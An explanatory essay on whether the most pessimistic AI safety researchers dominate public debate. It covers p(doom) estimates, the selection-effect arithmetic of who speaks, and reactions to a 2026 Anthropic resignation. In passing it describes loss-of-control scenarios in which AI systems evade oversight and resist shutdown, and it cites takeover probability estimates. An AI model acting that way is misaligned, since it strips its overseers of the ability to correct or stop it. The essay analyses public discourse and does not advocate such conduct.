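# Why the most pessimistic researchers may become the public face of AI safety

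## How a few voices can misrepresent a field

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing control of the systems they have built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy and secure systems, and control. It has an entry on the risk of losing control altogether, but much of the work is undramatic, and other entries cover secure infrastructure for running tests and checking that a system works as its designers intended. A large branch of the field, called alignment, works on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

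Some of these researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, for example at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs. Others work at institutes run by a few governments, or at nonprofits like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and by then MIRI had made communication with the public one of its priorities. The whole field is small, with about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, some 600 of them technical, according to a rough count based on staff pages and publications that probably misses some people.

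Hardly anyone outside AI safety reads its papers, so the public knows the field through researchers who give interviews, write books or post to large audiences. Some observers think these are mostly the most pessimistic researchers, because worry moves them to speak, employers keep their colleagues quiet, and the media reward stark claims. Others think nearly the opposite, that researchers at AI companies understate their fears in public. Both groups tend to judge how pessimistic a researcher is by a single number, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe.

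### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand among people already worried about AI, appeared in newspapers in 2023, and reached a much wider audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the online panic that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely share such estimates.

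The article gives several estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, without giving a timeframe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. The three men were answering different questions, so Amodei's higher figure doesn't show that he is the most worried.

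Part of the trouble is that people use p(doom) to cover different time spans. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists several meanings of the term: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence, if anyone does. He notes that at least one well-known podcaster apparently means at any point in the indefinite future.

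Suppose the chance of doom is 10% per decade and stays constant. The chance of getting through ten decades is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so p(doom) for the century is about 65%. On that assumption, someone who says "10%, ever" is far less worried than someone who says "10% in the next ten years", though both would appear as "10%" in a headline. The assumption is surely too simple. Many who worry expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In that case, converting one figure into the other requires a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and researchers disagree about that too.

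The event varies too. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, which might happen if they become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Humans could survive such a loss of control, perhaps for a long time.

One researcher's estimates can vary widely depending on the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at 46%, well above the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 20% and well below Yudkowsky at over 95%. The 46% was Christiano's 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die within those ten years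 at 20%. Nearly half of that 20% came from causes other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day and had only about half a significant figure of precision.

A comment under King's post describes a hypothetical conversation in which two people use "p(doom)" to mean different things. The first puts it at 90%, meaning the chance that humanity loses its say over the future. The second puts it at 5%, meaning the chance of extinction, but also thinks humanity is 95% likely to lose its say and considers that a worthwhile tradeoff. They come away believing they are 85 points apart, but the second speaker, who sounded calmer, actually gives a loss of say a probability 5 points higher than the first does.

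Finally, a p(doom) may or may not assume that people do something about the danger. Yudkowsky, who many readers assume coined the term, dislikes it partly for this reason. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wants "action-conditional doom", a probability that depends on what people do, and would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. The post itself recommends giving one probability for doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and another for doom all things considered. How hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions.

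A researcher can be gloomy about the present course and hopeful about coordination. Christiano's 22% estimate for a takeover allowed for realistic efforts to avoid one. With no policy effort at all, he guessed perhaps 50%, while conceding that "no effort" is hard to define. In September 2026 he wrote, as Axios quotes him, that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. People who repeat this forecast can easily leave out the condition.

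A pessimist here is a researcher whose p(doom) is well above the middle of the field, regardless of temperament or whether the estimate is right. The label is rough because researchers' estimates can answer different questions. Christiano might count as a pessimist based on his 46% estimate but not his 20% estimate, so anyone counting pessimists first has to decide which question the estimates should answer.

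### Four stages of selection

A selection effect is a distortion that happens when the people observed differ systematically from the group they are supposed to represent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard on his book, and audience members answered a short anonymous survey before and after it. Before the talk, the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched gave a median estimate in the 40–60% range for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

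People who attend a weekday evening talk on a book with that title don't represent any wider group, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They also give other reasons for the gap. Their question told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, it offered ranges to choose from where the researchers had typed in a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. A somewhat cleaner comparison uses a question they copied word for word, on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. The dates and populations still differ, so the gap doesn't show how large the selection effect is, though it would be surprising if self-selection played no part.

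The members of that audience selected themselves once, by attending. Selection can act at four stages between the general population and the AI safety researcher on television.

First, people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to enter the field, so safety researchers probably worry more than computer scientists in general. Kestin and Soares note that career selection could bias AI researchers in the opposite direction, towards low estimates, presumably because someone who expected building AI to end in catastrophe might have chosen other work.

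A researcher must then choose to speak. Most scientists never address a wide public. Alarm is a plausible motive for doing so, though fear of looking foolish discourages it. The researcher's employer can also limit what they say, by requiring approval for interviews or by contractually barring them from criticising the company. Editors, podcast hosts and social media users then choose which messages to pass on.

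Who enters AI safety research shapes the makeup of the field, which matters most when a journalist presents safety researchers as if they represented AI experts in general. Within the field, the public hears from those who choose to speak, are allowed to, and get media coverage.

### The arithmetic of who gets heard

Let *q* be the share of researchers who are pessimists. Let *a* be the pessimists' speaking rate, which is the share of them who state their views on AI risk to a wide public, and let *b* be the speaking rate of the other researchers. In a field of *N* people, *Nqa* pessimists speak and *N*(1 − *q*)*b* others do. *N* cancels out, and the pessimists' share of the speakers is

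*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 20% are pessimists (*q*). Suppose 10% of the pessimists speak publicly (*a*), and 2% of the other researchers do (*b*). Then 20 of the 200 pessimists speak, along with 16 of the 800 others. Pessimists make up 20 of the 36 speakers, or about 56%, even though they are only a fifth of the field and nine in ten of them keep quiet.

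The pessimists' share of speakers depends on the two rates only through the speaking ratio, *a* divided by *b*, which here equals 5. The field has one pessimist for every four others, so a ratio of 5 gives five pessimistic speakers for every four other speakers, or 56%. Halving both rates would halve the number of speakers but leave that share unchanged. With a speaking ratio of 1, pessimists would make up 20% of speakers, the same as their share of the field. With a ratio of one half, they would make up only 11%, and the public would hear less alarm than is typical of the field.

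The two rival views imply different speaking ratios. The ratio should be well above 1 if pessimists dominate the public discussion, and below 1 if employees hide their fears. It is a less exact test of the second view, because a worried researcher may speak in public but tone down their concerns. That person sounds to the public like one of the calmer majority, so a fair count of voices would include them in that group.

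A group's speaking rate is also the product of its rates at each stage after entry. The pessimists' 10% could arise because 50% of them want to speak, 50% of those get permission and 40% of those find an outlet. The others' 2% could come from 20%, 50% and 20%. The ratios between the two groups are then 2.5 for choice, 1 for permission and 2 for media pickup, which multiply to 5. In this example, employers silence half of the willing speakers in each group, so they don't change the mix of voices. They would change it only by silencing one group more than the other. If they let through only 10% of willing pessimists but still half of the others, the overall ratio would drop to 1. The speakers would then match the field even though employers had silenced 90% of the willing pessimists, so a representative set of voices doesn't prove that nobody is under pressure.

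The formula counts each speaker once, however often they speak. One researcher may give forty interviews and another only one, so the balance of airtime can differ a good deal from the balance of speakers. The result is also sensitive to small changes because there are so few speakers. If nine more calm researchers, out of the 784 who had stayed silent, went on podcasts, the pessimists' share of speakers would fall from 56% to 44%.

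### Unrepresentative, wrong or insincere

If the speaking ratio really is 5, the researchers whom the public hears are unrepresentative of their field, but they might still be right. The 20 outspoken pessimists in the example may understand AI better or worse than their colleagues do. We can find out by examining their arguments and the behaviour of AI systems, but not by counting interviews. Even a perfectly representative panel could be wrong, since a whole field can be mistaken.

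A layperson who cannot judge the technical arguments may sensibly treat expert opinion as evidence. But the fact that most of the experts they hear are frightened is good evidence only if those experts are representative of the field.

An accusation of insincerity needs different evidence. When Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%, many people read it either as a blunder or as "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Axios answers that influential people in AI had said much the same for years. That makes it less likely that the fear was invented for the share sale, but it is weaker evidence that Hubinger himself was sincere. Better evidence would be what he told colleagues in private, or what he said before there were any shares to sell.

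A selection effect doesn't require such dishonesty. Even if all 36 speakers in the example believe everything they say, the audience would still get the wrong idea of what the other 964 think.

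## The case that pessimists are over-represented

Those who think the public hears too much alarm about AI often begin by arguing that it never hears from the people who weren't convinced. Someone who reads a book about AI catastrophe and concludes that everyone may die has an obvious reason to tell people, while someone who finds the argument weak has little reason to write a rebuttal and goes back to other work. Nobody counts the unconvinced, so nobody knows how many there are or how carefully they read.

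Many sceptics see the case for extinction as a chain of premises that must all hold: a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, training will leave AI with harmful goals despite its developers' efforts, AI will keep improving until it far exceeds human ability, and nobody will notice the danger in time to shut it down. Someone who splits the argument into eight steps, and finds each 70% likely if the earlier ones hold, would put the chance that all eight hold at 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. This person more or less agrees with the pessimists at every step but is still fairly calm, and has eight moderate doubts to publish instead of a decisive objection.

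Pessimists reply that a long list of steps makes almost any forecast look unlikely, and that disaster could happen in ways the list leaves out. Some also complain that optimists rarely engage with the strongest versions of the arguments for danger. Sceptics can answer that this is what we would expect if most people who reject those arguments do so quietly. That's fair, but their silence doesn't prove much for the sceptics either, because these people might be few, or might have rejected a version of the argument that they half remembered.

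### Who goes into the field

Someone who puts the risk near zero will seldom spend a career trying to reduce it. This weakens a common argument for deferring to pessimists, that people seem more worried the longer they study the danger. Suppose 1,000 students read the same book on AI catastrophe, and it convinces 200 of them. One in ten of those 200 goes into safety research, as does one in a hundred of the rest, perhaps because they like the technical problems. The field gains 20 people who believe the book and 8 who don't. Believers make up 71% of the recruits but only 20% of the readers. Anyone comparing the two groups might think that years of study make people more worried, but in this example nobody changed their mind after finishing the book.

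Some pessimists expected an existential catastrophe long before AI became as capable as it is now. Shin makes this point in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn't the answer*, citing a New York Times article about scientists outside the leading companies. Today's systems can't have caused that belief. But someone who predicted powerful AI when few others did may deserve more credit for it.

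Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the panic of September 2026, fits the sceptics' account only in part. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, while at school, and it helped shape his fears. But when he joined OpenAI in 2023, he worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon stayed. He also recalled that AI improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected. His alarm seems to have grown with what he saw at work, much as pessimists say it does.

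Money may have strengthened the selection. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that rich technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade to persuade leading institutions that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The spending created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. It could have changed people's minds or only found jobs for people who already agreed, and the total doesn't show how much it did of each.

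Selection into safety research also makes other groups of experts look less worried. In the example, the 972 readers who stayed out of the field include 180 believers, or 18.5%, slightly less than the 20% among all the readers. The shift is small because few readers entered the field. It is probably small among real AI researchers too, since one large survey of them went out to some 20,000 people, many times the number who work in safety research. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility that some people avoid AI careers because they fear AI. This could distort expert opinion more, but nobody has counted these people either. AI researchers in general are therefore not an unbiased sample, though they are probably less biased than safety researchers.

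The same thing happens in other fields. People who prepare for pandemics presumably worry about them more than other doctors do, but they were still right to worry in 2020.

### Whom the surveys reach

Critics suspect a similar bias in the surveys that reporters use to describe expert opinion. The 2023 survey with a median estimate of 5% received 2,778 replies to 20,000 invitations, a response rate of about 14%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with two prominent researchers who chose not to answer. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because many were written from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every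 AI researcher accepts.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that such surveys attract people with less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", who tend to be junior. If researchers who share Dietterich's doubts were more likely than worried ones to decline, the true median would be below 5%. But more than 17,000 people didn't reply, and two of them are far too few to show even whether the median is too high or too low.

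Panels of skilled forecasters disagree just as widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts two of them. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. Another study drew on 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average prediction records, along with other experts. Its estimates for the end of this century were a 2.1% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of the population and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction.

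Part of the gap exists because the two studies used different dates and death tolls. If the risk were the same every year, the nine forecasters' 30.5% by 2200 would amount to about 15% by 2100. The larger study's 2.1% was for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so its figure for one that kills most of humanity can't logically be higher. Even after these adjustments, the nine forecasters' estimate is at least seven times the larger study's, so the choice of panel had a large effect on the result.

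Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She adds that the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". Pessimists object to relying on superforecasters because people earn that title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has had a chance to learn from their mistakes about 2100.

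### Which arguments people pass on

Frightening ideas may spread more easily than reassuring ones, regardless of who holds them. In remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, said that "ghost stories are contagious" and that being afraid is exciting. A story in which AI kills everyone has a plot that listeners can retell, while the case against it may consist of doubts about how machines acquire goals.

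Coxon's resignation post spread widely though it contained little argument. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) writes that it reached her group chat with other journalists, none of whom cover technology, which had never happened to her before. She found the post vague, with no proof and no specific examples that regulators could easily act on. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a polemic for the campaign group Pull the Plug, blames journalists for repeating estimates of the chance of extinction and seldom asking for evidence. By contrast, a sceptic inside an AI company, such as an Anthropic employee who announced a 0% chance of extinction, would hardly make the news.

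Sceptics outside the companies do get heard. Sara Hooker, a prominent AI researcher who once worked with Google and co-founded Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that the prospect of extinction doesn't keep her up at night. She worries more about misinformation and who gets access to the technology. But she was responding to a debate that Coxon had started, as was Véliz when The Irish Times interviewed her. If sceptics mostly appear in response to warnings, the pessimists decide when the public thinks about the subject and which question it considers. Neither woman appeared as a safety researcher, so their interviews could leave the impression that all safety researchers are alarmed.

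The sceptics claim only that a listener who has heard ten arguments for danger and one against can't infer from those numbers that the balance of argument is ten to one. A claim's popularity is not evidence against it, and some of the arguments for danger may circulate because people who examine them find them good.

### Sceptics inside the companies

In September 2026 the BBC reported that several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind didn't share Coxon's fears. They doubted that AI could develop to the point of causing mass death, and some responded to the latest warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They argued that predictions of extinction often depend on highly hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* relays the BBC's account in Albanian.

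Mesazhi's version refers to "several" people without giving an exact number. It names two and leaves a third anonymous. The anonymous person, a former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon when they both worked there, thought Coxon's new fear was exaggerated because he had offered so little detail or proof. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

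The other named source, Rishub Jain, spent seven years at DeepMind and founded an AI safety research company, Sampura Research, in the summer of 2026. He attributed the mockery partly to how long people have discussed the idea that AI would kill everyone, and said it wasn't a new thought for employees. Jain also said that experts hold more nuanced views than the public debate suggests, and pointed to concrete risks, such as users or hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

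His explanation makes the laughter hard to interpret. Employees might laugh at the warning because they find it silly, or because they have shared the fear for years and the rest of the world has only just noticed. Like Jain, an Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon treated the fear as familiar, writing in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The quotation comes from *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report in The Straits Times for which a dozen employees at several companies described the reaction.

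A dozen employees are no more a representative sample than "several" are. In both cases the reporters heard from people who were willing to talk, and each article needed staff who held the view it was about. The accounts also don't settle whose opinion should count for more. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote in a statement that appears in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he's right, the views of a few sceptics of unknown rank are weak evidence of what the people who run the research think, but he gave no figures.

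The BBC's report refutes the strongest version of Coxon's claim, that all "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, by naming a handful who don't. But a handful of names can't show whether the exceptions make up a tenth of the staff or most of it.

### Money and networks

Critics also say that organised money spreads the pessimists' message further than it would otherwise go. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, has studied how effective altruists raise awareness of AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, often through charitable giving, and some of its donors consider AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. In early 2024 Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether to let the movement "set the agenda for the AI industry" and its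 regulation. She said some people in the AI community felt that the attention to existential risk came at the expense of other issues.

Critics had the same suspicion about AI Impacts, which ran the survey of 20,000 researchers, because some of its money came from backers of effective altruism. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". The survey's median of 5% gives her defence some support, because a funder who wanted to frighten people would have hoped for a higher figure. Anyone who wants to show that Yudkowsky's 95% is far from typical will probably cite the 5%.

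Friends and AI safety advocates soon helped to spread Coxon's post, but by his own account they didn't supply his reasons for leaving the industry. He told Hindustan Times that the decision was his alone and that he consulted them only afterwards. Some of them were researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe, and some of the nonprofits' funders have links to effective altruism. Critics of AI regulation see a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. Few people had heard of Coxon before, so without this network's help his post might have reached far fewer readers.

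Some groups pay for attention directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has sponsored videos by popular YouTube creators. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects through a media programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. That subject could include job losses as well as catastrophe, and creators who take the money don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a paid video for ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

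Such payments probably affect how much airtime each researcher gets more than how many researchers speak, because creators choose whose work to explain and whom to interview. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, advised creators at the Berkeley event. He also appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary on AI.

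All this spending has not made extinction the public's main worry about AI. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns, below job losses and harm to relationships. The Inquirer reported that finding in April 2026, before Coxon's post, so it doesn't show how much the later amplification achieved. On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back well-funded political groups that accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress. A paid campaign can also spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Health charities, for example, buy advertisements about the dangers of smoking.

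A commercial version of the charge is that AI companies profit from fear. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, calls it "the ultimate sales pitch" and recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back an early model, GPT-2, as too dangerous, then later released it without disaster. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) acknowledges that readers can't verify the latest warnings. But its reporters had spoken for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI who sounded increasingly frightened, and they thought it reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models.

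Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He told the Inquirer he was instead concerned that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

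## The case that the public hears too little alarm

Kokotajlo's complaint fits a different account of the public debate, in which frightened researchers either keep quiet or speak so mildly that nobody notices their fear. For example, a researcher at an AI company might tell friends that AI could well kill everyone, then tell a reporter that the technology needs careful handling. The reporter would quote the researcher accurately, but readers wouldn't learn how worried the researcher is.

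Pessimists can make up most of a field's public speakers and still leave the public too calm, if enough of them phrase their views mildly. In the earlier example, pessimists were 20% of the field but 20 of its 36 public speakers. If 15 of those 20 speak so cautiously that listeners take them for members of the calmer majority, the audience counts 5 pessimists among 36 speakers, or 14%, and thinks the field is less worried than it is. With 12 such speakers the audience would still hear slightly too much alarm (22%), and with 13 slightly too little (19%).

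### Coxon's resignation

The best-known source for this account is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes much of the thread he posted on X. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself, and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

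He then wrote that many leaders and senior researchers at these companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear privately. If he's right, an interview with a senior figure is a poor guide to what that person fears.

Coxon later told WIRED that his colleagues used the word "endgame" and described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). People who talk like this clearly think the stakes are enormous and the time is short. But the phrases don't include a probability of disaster, and someone who expected AI to turn out well could also call this period crunch time.

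Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that employees must stay six months before they can keep any of their shares. He left two months too early and so, he said, had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, though he had accused that company of gambling with people's lives too. Giving up the shares is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show how accurately he judged his colleagues.

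Coxon was more measured in interviews than in the thread. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. On CNN he said that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. These qualifications made his position clearer, though a suspicious listener might say that he was now couching his own phrasing. Some of the senior people he criticised may also have been trying to make their positions clearer when they qualified their statements to the press.

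Part of his thread also weakens his claim about hidden fear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and people who haven't fully absorbed a danger can't be hiding their terror of it. He may have meant that OpenAI's leaders were afraid and its ordinary staff weren't. Otherwise the claim fits Anthropic better, but he had worked there for only four months. In the thread, he didn't name anyone who had told the press one thing and him another, or say how many such people he knew.

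Coxon may also have heard an unusual amount of fear. People tend to confide their worries to someone likely to share them, and he had been reading about the dangers of AI since school. Private talk also isn't always more honest than public talk. Someone who says "we're all going to die" after a bad week at work may put the odds quite low when asked for a number.

Other researchers had spoken out on leaving AI companies, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". We would expect this pattern if employment restrains people from speaking, whether through formal rules or a wish to protect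 colleagues. We would also expect it if the most worried employees are the most likely to quit, in which case those who remain may be holding back less alarm.

### The replies from colleagues

Some of Coxon's colleagues spoke out without leaving. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of over 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* describes a follow-up in which he called the risk from current models "low". He was worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. His estimate runs to 2036, so it supports Coxon's fear but doesn't confirm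 Coxon's timeline, which ended in 2030.

Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* includes his note that he was writing in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

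If Marks is also right that concern rises with seniority, the people reporters most want to interview are the most worried, and they have the most reason to watch their words because the public treats what they say as company policy. But the pattern may come from Anthropic's history rather than from seniority itself. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic because of disagreements over safety, so its earliest recruits may have been unusually worried when they arrived, and many of them will be senior by now. Concern could then rise with rank at Anthropic but not at a company with a different history.

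These four people all work or have worked on safety, and they chose to reply. Colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating may have kept quiet. The replies are good evidence that some well-placed people share his fear, but not that most AI developers do.

The replies also count somewhat against Coxon's claim about hedging. Hubinger, a senior researcher, gave a frightening number under his own name while still employed. Others had already raised the alarm more gently. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written earlier that month that the times call for "extreme caution". Axios reported that days before Coxon's post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. In July, more than 1,300 people at AI companies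 had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to pace AI development.

Coxon's defenders could answer that he was complaining about exactly this gentle wording. An appeal for caution, or for tools to "deliberately pace" the technology, could come from someone worried about job losses, so readers can't tell from it that its author fears for their lives.

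A company can leave the public too calm without anyone misstating their beliefs, if it mostly answers questions about the models it already has. In August, Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models would turn against their developers' intentions and exploit a powerful organisation's systems. It also rated as low, though with less confidence than before, the risk that highly capable AI could carry out automated research that led to catastrophe. The assessment makes Anthropic seem much calmer than Hubinger, its alignment science lead, but he also considers the risk from current models low. His figure of over 10% is for systems that people may build in the next ten years.

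### Why a worried researcher might sound calm

One reason people in the field give for understating the danger is that alarm could itself do harm. A frightened government might rush to build powerful AI before its rivals do, or pass badly designed laws. This concern is strongest for people with the highest estimates of the danger, because those estimates are the most likely to cause a panic. Some may fear being accused of causing a panic more than they fear causing one.

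Concern for reputation can also keep pessimists quiet, since a researcher who calls a catastrophe likely sounds more like a doomsday prophet than one who calls it unlikely but worth preventing. High estimates also take longer to defend, because most people assume that life will go on much as before. And someone who doubts that humanity can handle AI may also doubt that it can handle a public debate about AI. These pressures would all push the speaking ratio below 1, whereas the sceptics' account assumes that worry makes people speak. The same person could easily have reasons both to speak and to stay quiet.

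In climate science, observers could check whether experts had been too cautious. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues drew on studies that compared earlier projections with what happened later. They concluded that scientists had underestimated at least some of the main effects of warming, particularly in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research. Overestimates also occurred, but less often. They called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came partly from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion.

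The same norms probably affect AI researchers, many of whom trained as scientists. Coxon's remark that senior people want "to sound sensible" describes a similar motive. But climate scientists could learn that a projection was too low by measuring the warming and its effects, while no measurement today can show that a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade should have been 30%.

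The climate finding is also about what scientists published, often in large groups that had to agree on the wording, so the closest equivalent in AI is a document like the Singapore Consensus rather than a post on X. It doesn't show that the scientists were privately more frightened, since many may have sincerely believed projections that turned out too low. AI researchers routinely share their estimates of the probability of doom, so their field may have weaker norms of restraint than climate science.

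Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and Hubinger said recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This is one person's recollection, and faster progress makes extinction more likely only if other parts of the argument for danger also hold.

### Soares's case for bluntness

Nate Soares thinks hedging misleads people about both the speaker's opinion and how seriously to take the danger. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before his book came out, he argues that listeners take their cue from how a speaker behaves. If a speaker raises the possibility of extinction apologetically, listeners learn that it is a shameful thing to believe and dismiss it. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat.

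He adds that people become suspicious when a request is too small for the danger that prompts it. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its supporters really feared that everyone might die, he asks, why would they request so little? He believes politicians saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry, one that would protect the biggest companies from competition.

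Researchers who voice only milder worries may also misjudge their listeners. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much greater worry.

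A friend of Soares's who helped draft SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its failure. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. He offers the reception of his book as better evidence, because the book doesn't soften its case. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time.

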